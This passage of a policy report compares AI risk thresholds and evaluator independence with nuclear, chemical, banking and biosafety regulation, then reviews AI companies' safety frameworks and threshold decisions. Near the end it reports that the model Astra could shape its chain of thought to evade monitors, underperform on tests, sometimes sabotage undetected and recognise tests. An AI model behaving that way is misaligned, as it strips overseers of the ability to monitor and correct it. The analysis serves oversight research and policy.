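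Newman and colleagues object that Google alone decided how to set its cyber threshold for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the model had crossed it and how to respond. They also doubt that industry associations are independent, because frontier developers provide nearly all their funding. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues also saw conflicts of interest as a serious problem in setting thresholds.

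### How independent are outside evaluators?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will fund its work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. An evaluator that has a larger contract with the developer has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

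METR has a stronger position. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six of them have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly.

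Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. A company with this power could hire five evaluators and approve only the most favourable report. Reuters also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

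Redactions can leave the public with a conclusion it cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers go faster, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

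That assessment, which began before the September pledge, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic. The assessment covered one question at one company, so evaluators would need many more staff to examine every major release in such depth.

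Shorter reviews can still be useful. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and both found new vulnerabilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) also publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

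But an evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on good relationships with companies. This reliance affected how it designed the project, made it slower to contest redactions, and in some cases led it to refrain from making an unflattering claim. A less candid evaluator might make the same concessions without disclosing them.

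Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

A weak test is also no more accurate when an independent evaluator runs it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the settings tested. Even METR, which has the right to investigate Anthropic and publish its findings, has no reported power to stop a release. Anthropic chooses its evaluators and decides how to respond to what they find.

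## How do other safety regulators act on risk estimates they do not fully trust?

Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical plants and banks can refuse permission, a power that outside evaluators do not have over AI developers. But the risk estimates these regulators receive can also be wrong by large factors, so they have had to decide how much weight to give them.

### Seven analyses of one chemical plant

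Between 1998 and 2001, an EU-funded project called ASSURANCE had seven teams analyse the risk from the same ammonia storage plant, using the same documents. The teams came from organisations that do this work professionally, such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research institute TNO. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared the results.

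Six teams estimated how often each accident on a shared list would happen. For the rupture of a ten-inch pipe, the highest estimate was 1 in 2,500 a year and the lowest was 1 in 50 million, a 20,000-fold difference. Much of this difference arose because the teams interpreted the task differently. One team considered 10 metres of pipe and others considered 900, and some assumed the pipe was in use all year while another assumed 20 hours a year. When the teams repeated the estimate for 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year, the difference fell to a factor of about six.

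Common assumptions did not always help. Even after the teams adopted them, the highest estimate for an accident with the arm that unloads ammonia trucks was 14,000 times the lowest. One team had divided this accident into four causes but found failure data for only one. It relied on judgement for the other three, and those made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been about 40 times the lowest. For a ruptured truck tank, common assumptions increased the spread from about 150-fold to about 3,000-fold.

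The teams also disagreed about consequences. For a ruptured ship's tank, their estimates of how far a potentially lethal concentration of ammonia would travel in unfavourable weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Their assumptions about how much of the ammonia would evaporate from the water ranged from 8% to 60%. When they analysed the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that its entire contents escaped at once, others that the surrounding concrete wall held the liquid, and one that 40% of the roof broke.

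These differences would matter to anyone deciding where to allow new homes. One team calculated that a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000 up to an average of 1,310 metres from the plant, while another calculated that it would fall below 1 in a million beyond 820 metres. For a typical house 1,000 metres away, their estimates would therefore differ by more than a factor of ten.

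The teams agreed more closely on which accidents were most and least likely. They also agreed that the plant exceeded the Dutch limit for accidents with many victims. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the limit was 10 people affected, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000. But the project had invented an unusually dense population around the plant, which made this an easy case. If a tenth as many people had been affected, some teams would have passed the plant and others would have failed it.

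The seventh team counted how many independent barriers would have to fail before an accident could happen, instead of estimating probabilities, and it ranked the dangers quite differently from the other teams. Lauridsen and colleagues say this was mainly because the method ignored how strong each barrier was. A conditional ban on an AI model has the same weakness if inspectors check only that the required safeguards exist.

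Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier European exercise in which each team's own error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. An AI regulator who receives one estimate with a narrow interval should therefore be wary of it, and could commission another from a separate team to see how much the answer depends on who did the work.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a similar problem with its first estimate of the risk from nuclear power, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). According to the NRC, the study was the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers traced the sequences of events that could lead to a serious accident, worked out which combinations of faults could cause each event, and estimated the probabilities. The estimates of AI-assisted bioterrorism described earlier use the same basic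 approach with far fewer steps.

In 1977, the NRC asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not determine whether its estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain the study's error bounds were too narrow but could not say by how much.

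The study had too little data for many components and dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a fire, disables several safety systems at once. These problems could make a reactor look safer than it was. But the study also made cautious assumptions and left out operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which could make a reactor look more dangerous than it was. Lewis and colleagues could not tell which errors were larger. In an interview on *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right and that there was no way to measure whether they were.

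The nuclear industry was more confident about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high and at most four times too low. But it also argued that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the NRC's conclusion that the study's figure for overall risk was not reliable. The NRC still kept the method, as Lewis and colleagues had recommended. They thought it was useful for finding a reactor's weak points, but advised against using it to calculate absolute probabilities without adequate data.

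Events soon supported this advice. The study had identified human error, small coolant leaks and disturbances in normal operation as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Six months later, in March 1979, all three contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. An AI risk model might similarly help regulators decide which safeguards to strengthen, even when its estimate of total risk is too uncertain to compare with a threshold.

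### Approximate limits for American reactors

The NRC now relies heavily on risk estimates when a nuclear plant's owner wants to change something, such as how often it tests certain valves. In 1986, the NRC adopted safety goals under which a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks people face. The NRC uses these goals, which are not legal limits, to help decide whether plants need new safety requirements. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, applies the same goals to individual changes.

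The guide's main measure is core-damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that a reactor's core will suffer serious damage. The regulator's response depends on how much a proposed change would increase that frequency.

| Increase in core-damage frequency | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million a year | Considers the change, usually without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
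| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 a year | Considers the change only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 a year | Does not normally consider the change |

Suppose a plant's total is 5 in 100,000 a year, and its owner proposes a change that would add 5 in a million. The total would still be below 1 in 10,000, so the NRC would consider the change. It would not normally consider the same change at a plant whose total was already 2 in 10,000. Similar limits, each ten times lower, apply to accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby could escape.

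The NRC limits both the increase in risk and the total, which reduces the risk creep described earlier. It also expects owners to track the cumulative effect. An AI regulator could likewise limit both the risk that each new model adds and the combined risk from all available models, but it would then have to decide which developer must hold back when the combined risk reaches the limit.

The NRC can reject a change even when it is within the limits. The owner also has to show that the plant would keep enough backup protection and safety margin, and must monitor the effects afterwards. The estimate leaves out some contributors to risk, such as how a company runs its plant, because analysts have no accepted method for calculating them.

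The NRC reviews a proposal more closely as the risk estimate approaches a limit. An owner far below the limits may need only a simple calculation, but one close to a limit must provide more detail and show that the change would generally stay within the limits under other reasonable assumptions. If a different but reasonable assumption about human error would push the estimate over the limit, the owner must explain why that assumption does not apply, add protection or monitor the plant more closely. The same requirement would make it harder for an AI developer to pass by lowering each factor slightly, because the regulator would ask what happens when the factors are slightly higher.

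The NRC describes the lines between the three levels as "intentionally blurry" because the estimates are too approximate to decide a case alone. An owner can argue that an increase above 1 in 100,000 deserves consideration, for example because the calculation was unusually cautious. This is close to Koessler and colleagues' view that thresholds should inform decisions. However, the limits are firm when owners approve their own changes, and an owner whose estimate is over the limit has to ask the NRC before going ahead.

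The NRC also sets the limits cautiously. It acknowledges that it could in theory allow larger increases and still protect the public adequately, but it permits only small ones because of uncertainty and because new safety problems continue to emerge. It handles some of the uncertainty with this safety margin and the rest with closer review.

### A firm limit and a guide value in the Netherlands

Dutch regulators have combined a strict rule and a discretionary one for the same chemical plants. For new plants, Lauridsen and colleagues list a limit of 1 in a million a year on individual risk, the chance that an accident kills a person who is always at a particular place. Existing plants had a limit of 1 in 100,000. From 2004, Dutch law made 1 in a million a binding limit for homes and other vulnerable buildings, and gave existing sites time to comply. Even if a local authority needed housing,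 it could not approve new homes where the risk exceeded the limit.

Group risk, the chance that one accident kills many people, had only a guide value, which follows the same formula as the Dutch nuclear limit described earlier. A local authority could allow a risk above this value, but it had to justify the decision and consider safer alternatives, measures at the plant, and whether people could escape and emergency services could cope.

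The ASSURANCE results suggest a practical reason for treating individual and group risk limits differently. The teams' average distances for the individual limit of 1 in a million ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, a factor of two. For group risk, their estimates of the number of people affected at a given frequency differed by a factor of 100. These figures measure different things, and even the twofold difference in distance means that one team's restricted area was four times as large as another's. But a planner who must apply a limit mechanically could do so more easily with the distances than with the numbers of people affected.

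Dutch authorities also reduced disagreement by prescribing how analysts calculate the risk. Several ASSURANCE teams took failure rates from published collections, including the Dutch government's "Purple Book", but sometimes chose different numbers from the same source. Dutch regulations later specified the software as well as the method. Two competent analysts should then get nearly the same result for the same plant, and a company has less room to choose convenient assumptions.

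A prescribed method makes estimates consistent without necessarily making them accurate. If the official failure rate for a valve is ten times too low, every analyst will make the same mistake, and their agreement may give regulators false confidence. For AI, a standard method would make developers' estimates easier to compare and harder to manipulate. But it would have to change quickly when evidence showed it had missed a route to harm.

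In January 2024, a new Dutch planning law, the Environment and Planning Act, changed how authorities handle group risk but kept the individual risk limit of 1 in a million. Authorities now start from maps of "attention areas", where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could harm people indoors, and have to consider how to protect the people there. The focus is less on calculating how often accidents happen and more on what an accident could do and which protective measures are available.

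### The traffic-light test for banks

Bank regulators can check risk estimates against results much more often. Large banks use their own models to estimate how much they could lose from trading in a day. Regulators use these estimates to set the capital each bank must hold against losses. Capital is expensive, so a bank, like an AI developer, has a reason to understate its risk.

The *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, tests banks' risk estimates by comparing them with actual losses. A bank's loss should be no larger than its model's estimate on 99% of days, so over 250 trading days an accurate model should have two or three "exceptions", days when the loss is larger. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

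By chance, an accurate model can have five exceptions and a poor one only four. If each day's result is independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of each outcome. The table compares an accurate model with one that covers losses on only 97% of days.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Accurate model (99%) | Inaccurate model (97%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 (green) | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 (yellow) | 10.8% | 65.1% |
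| 10 or more (red) | 0.02% | 22.1% |

If daily results follow a normal distribution, a model that covers 97% of days rather than 99% understates the risk measure by about a fifth. With a single threshold at five exceptions, supervisors would wrongly reject about 11% of accurate models. Raising the threshold to ten would lead them to accept about 78% of models that cover only 97% of days. The Basel Committee rejected a single threshold because no number of exceptions kept both errors low.

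In the yellow zone, the supervisor should encourage the bank to explain the result before the supervisor acts. The bank may be able to show that its model was sound and that markets moved in an unusual way. But the yellow zone also carries a recommended penalty, which grows with the number of exceptions. Regulators normally multiply the bank's risk estimate by at least three to set its capital requirement. With five exceptions, the recommended multiplier is 3.4, so the bank needs about 13% more capital.

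In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier to four almost automatically. Only about 1 in 4,000 accurate models would land there by chance, so a long investigation before the penalty would rarely spare a bank from being penalized by mistake. The bank can continue trading, but it needs a third more capital and has to improve its model.

This arrangement makes it less profitable to understate risk. A bank that lowers its estimates needs less capital at first, but it will probably have more exceptions and face a higher multiplier later. An AI developer that understates the yearly risk of an epidemic faces no such correction, because even a large underestimate would probably go unnoticed for years.

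The test also has limits as a check on catastrophic risk. A contributor to *Panel Discussion*, a set of expert comments on the banking rules, questioned the test's criteria and objected that the consequences of failing were vague and left largely to regulators. Trading losses tend to cluster during a crisis, so the assumption that they are independent can fail. 250 days of results can show whether a model is right about losses expected a few times a year, but very little about a crash that happens once in 50 years. The Basel Committee has since replaced the 1996 rules but kept backtesting, and its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* (2022) extends it to individual trading desks.

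An AI regulator could use a similar test for harms that happen often. If a developer predicted that no more than 1% of attempts to misuse a model would get past its safeguards, outside testers could make 250 independent attempts and count the successes. Four successes would be consistent with the prediction, but ten would be strong evidence against it. The regulator would still have to judge how many people would try to misuse the model and how much damage they could do.

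### A pause, then a review, then another pause

The United States has used both a funding ban and case-by-case scrutiny for "gain-of-function" experiments that make viruses more contagious or more deadly. Scientists usually run these experiments to learn how a pandemic might start. A laboratory accident could itself start a pandemic, but the probability is extremely hard to estimate.

In October 2014, after several safety failures at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or transmissible, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Officials wanted time to commission an assessment of the risks and benefits and to write a policy. They had not calculated that the risk exceeded a limit, and they allowed some projects to continue in the meantime.

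The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a review of individual proposals. Before the Department of Health and Human Services funded an experiment likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, a panel considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The panel could recommend funding the experiment, funding it with extra precautions, or refusing it. Only a handful of projects were reviewed in the first years, and critics complained that the department did not name the reviewers.

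In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a stricter policy. It also ended funding for such work in countries including China. The order overrode a broader review policy that the previous administration had scheduled to take effect the same week.

The 2014 pause was a temporary ban of the kind discussed earlier. Officials used the delay to commission the assessment, but the research was on hold for more than three years. The later review allowed work to resume without a reliable risk estimate, but it had no numerical limit, so outsiders could not easily judge whether the panel was too lenient. Neither arrangement proved stable. A stated limit might not have prevented the 2025 reversal, but it would have given both sides something more specific to dispute.

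The rules also applied only to federally funded research. A privately funded laboratory could do the same experiment without the panel's approval. Most frontier AI developers rely on private money, so a government that wanted to control releases this way would need a power other than withholding grants.

### Two thresholds and the space between them

Nuclear and banking regulators use two thresholds. Exceeding the lower one prompts closer scrutiny, while exceeding the upper one normally leads to refusal or a penalty. The British nuclear safety limits described earlier follow the same pattern.

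| | Below the lower threshold | Between the thresholds | Above the upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor changes | Simple review | Closer review and a limit on total risk | Normally no consideration |
| Bank risk models | No response | More information and a graded penalty | Near-automatic penalty |
| British nuclear safety | Broadly acceptable | Reduce risk under the ALARP rule | Unacceptable |

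Suppose an operator whose risk falls between the two British thresholds could install a valve that would cost £3 million and prevent harm valued at £1 million. The valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the operator can refuse to install it only if a cost of three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and British regulators expect operators to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the risk is greater.

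This also gives some protection against a bad estimate. If the true risk is five times the operator's figure, the valve prevents harm worth £5 million and was worth buying. The burden of proof also helps, because in a British prosecution the employer must show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. But ALARP works best when engineers know what a safeguard costs and roughly how much it reduces the risk. AI developers often know the cost but can only guess at the reduction.

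Two thresholds reduce the harm from an inaccurate estimate only if they are far enough apart. Suppose the risk estimate for an AI model could be wrong by a factor of 12 in either direction, as in the earlier examples. If the upper threshold is ten times the lower one, a model with an estimate at the upper threshold has about a 6% chance that its true risk is below the lower one. If the upper threshold is 100 times the lower one, as in British nuclear safety, the chance falls to about 0.1%. A model with an estimate at the lower threshold has the same chances that its true risk is above the upper one.

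A wide gap between the thresholds, however, means the regulator must examine more models closely. If the thresholds were 0.01 and 1 percentage point of added risk, most of the models that worried anyone might fall between them. If the available tests were poor, the regulator would often learn nothing from examining them. A better risk estimate allows a narrower gap, so fewer cases depend on judgement.

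### What AI regulators would have to do without

Nuclear and chemical engineers have databases of how often pumps, valves and pipes fail, some built up over decades. Banks get a new result to compare with their risk estimates every trading day. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophic harm from AI. The ASSURANCE teams' estimates differed enormously even though the teams had failure databases to consult, so AI analysts, who have none, should expect at least as much disagreement.

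Reactors also change slowly. When the NRC considers a change, it has a risk assessment of the plant as the owner built and operates it, and most of the plant stays the same. A new frontier model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and its developer may replace it within a year. The NRC's approach might work better for a smaller change, such as giving a deployed model access to a new tool, because the developer could estimate how much the tool adds to a risk it has already studied.

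The NRC can also rely on risk assessment standards and on models that experts have published, reviewed and widely adopted. AI has no equivalent. A regulator could prescribe a method anyway, as the Dutch did, and accept that the first version would be crude. It would then be unwise to refuse or approve an AI model solely because the official calculation was slightly above or below a limit.

The fourth advantage, an independent regulator, depends less on scientific progress. NRC staff judge each application themselves, and the owner has to justify its methods and data. Most of the discretion belongs to a public authority with no financial interest in the result. At an AI company, the people using that discretion may be the ones who want to release the model. A rule modelled on the NRC's rule for self-approved changes could require a company that exceeds a threshold to stop and ask an independent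 body, and only that body could decide that the estimate was too cautious.

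## What have AI companies promised, and what did they do when a model reached a threshold?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves what happens when a model reaches a threshold, under safety frameworks that they wrote and can change. Most of these frameworks are conditional bans, in which the company promises not to deploy a model that reaches a capability threshold until it has adequate safeguards. Since 2025, developers have several times concluded that a model had reached a threshold, or that they could not rule it out. In the best-known cases, they added safeguards and released the model. They have also held back a model and paused training, but often for reasons that no published threshold clearly covered.

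### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets separate High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets from start to finish. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

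OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises a conditional ban on developing it further until the company has specified which safeguards would be good enough.

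The process also includes further scrutiny. OpenAI first runs automated tests. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can then ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. Once staff have proposed safeguards, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or ask for stronger ones. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

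Outsiders cannot easily tell how strong this internal check is. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The wording of these promises has also become less definite. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model's risk from low to critical and could deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below. The 2025 version dropped the low and medium ratings, so release now depends on whether OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient.

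Three other frameworks from 2025 have a similar structure. One is from Google DeepMind, one is from Meta, and one is jointly from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

| Framework | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: safeguards before deployment | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
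| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold: internal bodies review and approve a response plan | Critical capability level: general release only after they accept a safety case |
| Meta | High: no release until safeguards lower the risk | Critical: stop development if safeguards cannot lower the risk |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yellow line: stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Red line: suspend development or deployment |

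METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies set conditions for halting both development and deployment. Each company decides whether its own conditions have been met. Google DeepMind's list of the bodies that may review a response plan, quoted in the 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*, includes only bodies that belong to Google.

The Chinese framework most clearly separates the threshold for a warning from the threshold for stopping. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a red line, much as Raman and colleagues recommend. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested recent models in 2025, it found that none had crossed a red line. It could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, which calls for tighter safeguards and controlled deployment.

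### Where risk estimates and rivals come in

None of these frameworks sets a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework requires staff to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, but gives no figure for what counts as "sufficiently" small. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, argues that this makes the framework a weak commitment, because OpenAI has said little about how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

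Meta's framework comes closer to a risk threshold. Its Critical level depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a particular catastrophic scenario. Staff therefore have to consider both the model's test results and how the harm would happen, but they do not have to say how likely the harm is.

Anthropic publishes its overall judgements of risk in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, concludes that severe hidden misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) across its models' behaviour is "very unlikely", and that the expected harm from misalignment the company already knows about is "low". A regulator with a limit of 0.1 percentage points could not use these judgements, since one analyst might call a 1 in 20 chance very unlikely and another might reserve the phrase for 1 in 10,000. Anthropic also changed its thresholds for the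 automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between the previous report and this one, which makes it harder to compare their conclusions.

Several companies' policies take rivals' actions into account. For example, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

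Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards that stop only 50%. OpenAI might then lower its own figure to 60%. If the rival had made the same promise, it could not then go below 50%, because it would have to stay above OpenAI's 60%. The clause therefore prevents developers from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, but it allows the others to weaken theirs almost to the level of the least careful developer.

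To decide whether a model is High in biology, OpenAI staff compare the help it gives a novice to the help that tools available in 2021 gave. Because this baseline is fixed, it avoids the risk creep described earlier, and rivals affect only how strong the safeguards have to be.

Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's threshold covers only models that "uniquely" enable an attack, so a model does not reach it if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, including from a rival's model.

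### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic said it would pause the training of more powerful models, not just their release, if its safety measures had not kept up with their capabilities.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Much of the new policy consists of regular risk reports and a public "roadmap" of safety goals.

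Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in TIME's *Exclusive: Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He argued that it would help no one if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors carried on. Anthropic also argued that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

The argument is reasonable when, as in the earlier example, a rival would probably cause the same harm anyway. But the leading developers usually have similarly capable models, so the exception could apply most of the time. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models scored about the same on one index of general capability in November 2026. A promise to pause only with a clear lead would not have bound either company then.

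In the TIME article, Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. A risk report can describe each model as slightly riskier than the last without anyone having to decide whether the risk has become too high.

The roadmap gives outsiders something to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its "bug bounty", which pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal with an automated system on 6 October, nearly three months early. This is useful work, but Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of success, and missing a goal does not carry the consequence that the old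 policy attached to inadequate safeguards.

### Acting before anyone was sure

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safety measures because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had been able to rule this out for earlier models. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed the measures. It added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous answers, and made the model's weights harder to steal.

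OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI extended this approach to cybersecurity, planning as though each new model could be High.

These decisions work like a safety margin, and a false positive costs only some refused requests for users and some money for the company.

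Under a strict ban, the same caution would have kept Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent off the market, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have had a strong reason to argue that the models were below the threshold. The two cases suggest that developers are more willing to admit a model may have reached a threshold when the consequence is mild. They do not show what a developer would do if its safeguards were inadequate and the only honest response was to stop.

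### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

This slowed development but did not stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.) Some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other workloads stayed on hold. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as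 running the systems it covered.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model and said it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release. It had already restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on 28 August. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong, but some results pointed the other way. In tests led by OpenAI's experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests by Irregular, an outside security company, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and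 Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. To avoid the Critical label, OpenAI could have used these results to argue that Astra had not broken into "many" hardened systems. It deserves credit for not doing so, although the label did not prevent a quick release.

OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders. It also trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. On one set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse every request, OpenAI also relied on other safeguards, such as classifiers and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity.

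One of those layers, monitoring, had become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected.

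OpenAI's main reply was that Astra was less likely to misbehave in the first place. In simulated tests with tempting opportunities to break into surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. Astra could sometimes recognise tests, which further weakens the evidence from these tests.

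### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also said in 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. It does not appear to have published an updated framework by December 2026, although in August it promised to "evolve" the existing one.

OpenAI can argue that it met the main condition, because it strengthened its controls as soon as Critical capability seemed possible, stopped the work that did not comply, and confirmed the rating only after the stricter controls were in place. On this reading, it specified the safeguards in August and did not need a complete halt.

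OpenAI settled the condition after it knew which model had to meet it. The critique of the 2025 framework had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The people who decided what would be adequate for Astra also knew what safeguards the company had, how much a delay would cost, and how soon it hoped to launch. OpenAI published only a summary of its argument that the safeguards were sufficient, and the full argument is in an internal report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI would have set a higher standard a year earlier.

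This is a fixable weakness in how OpenAI used a conditional ban. A company could specify in advance, for example, what share of expert jailbreak attempts its safeguards must stop and how often its monitors must catch deliberate sabotage. Without such figures, a conditional ban gives the company much the same discretion as an open-ended review.

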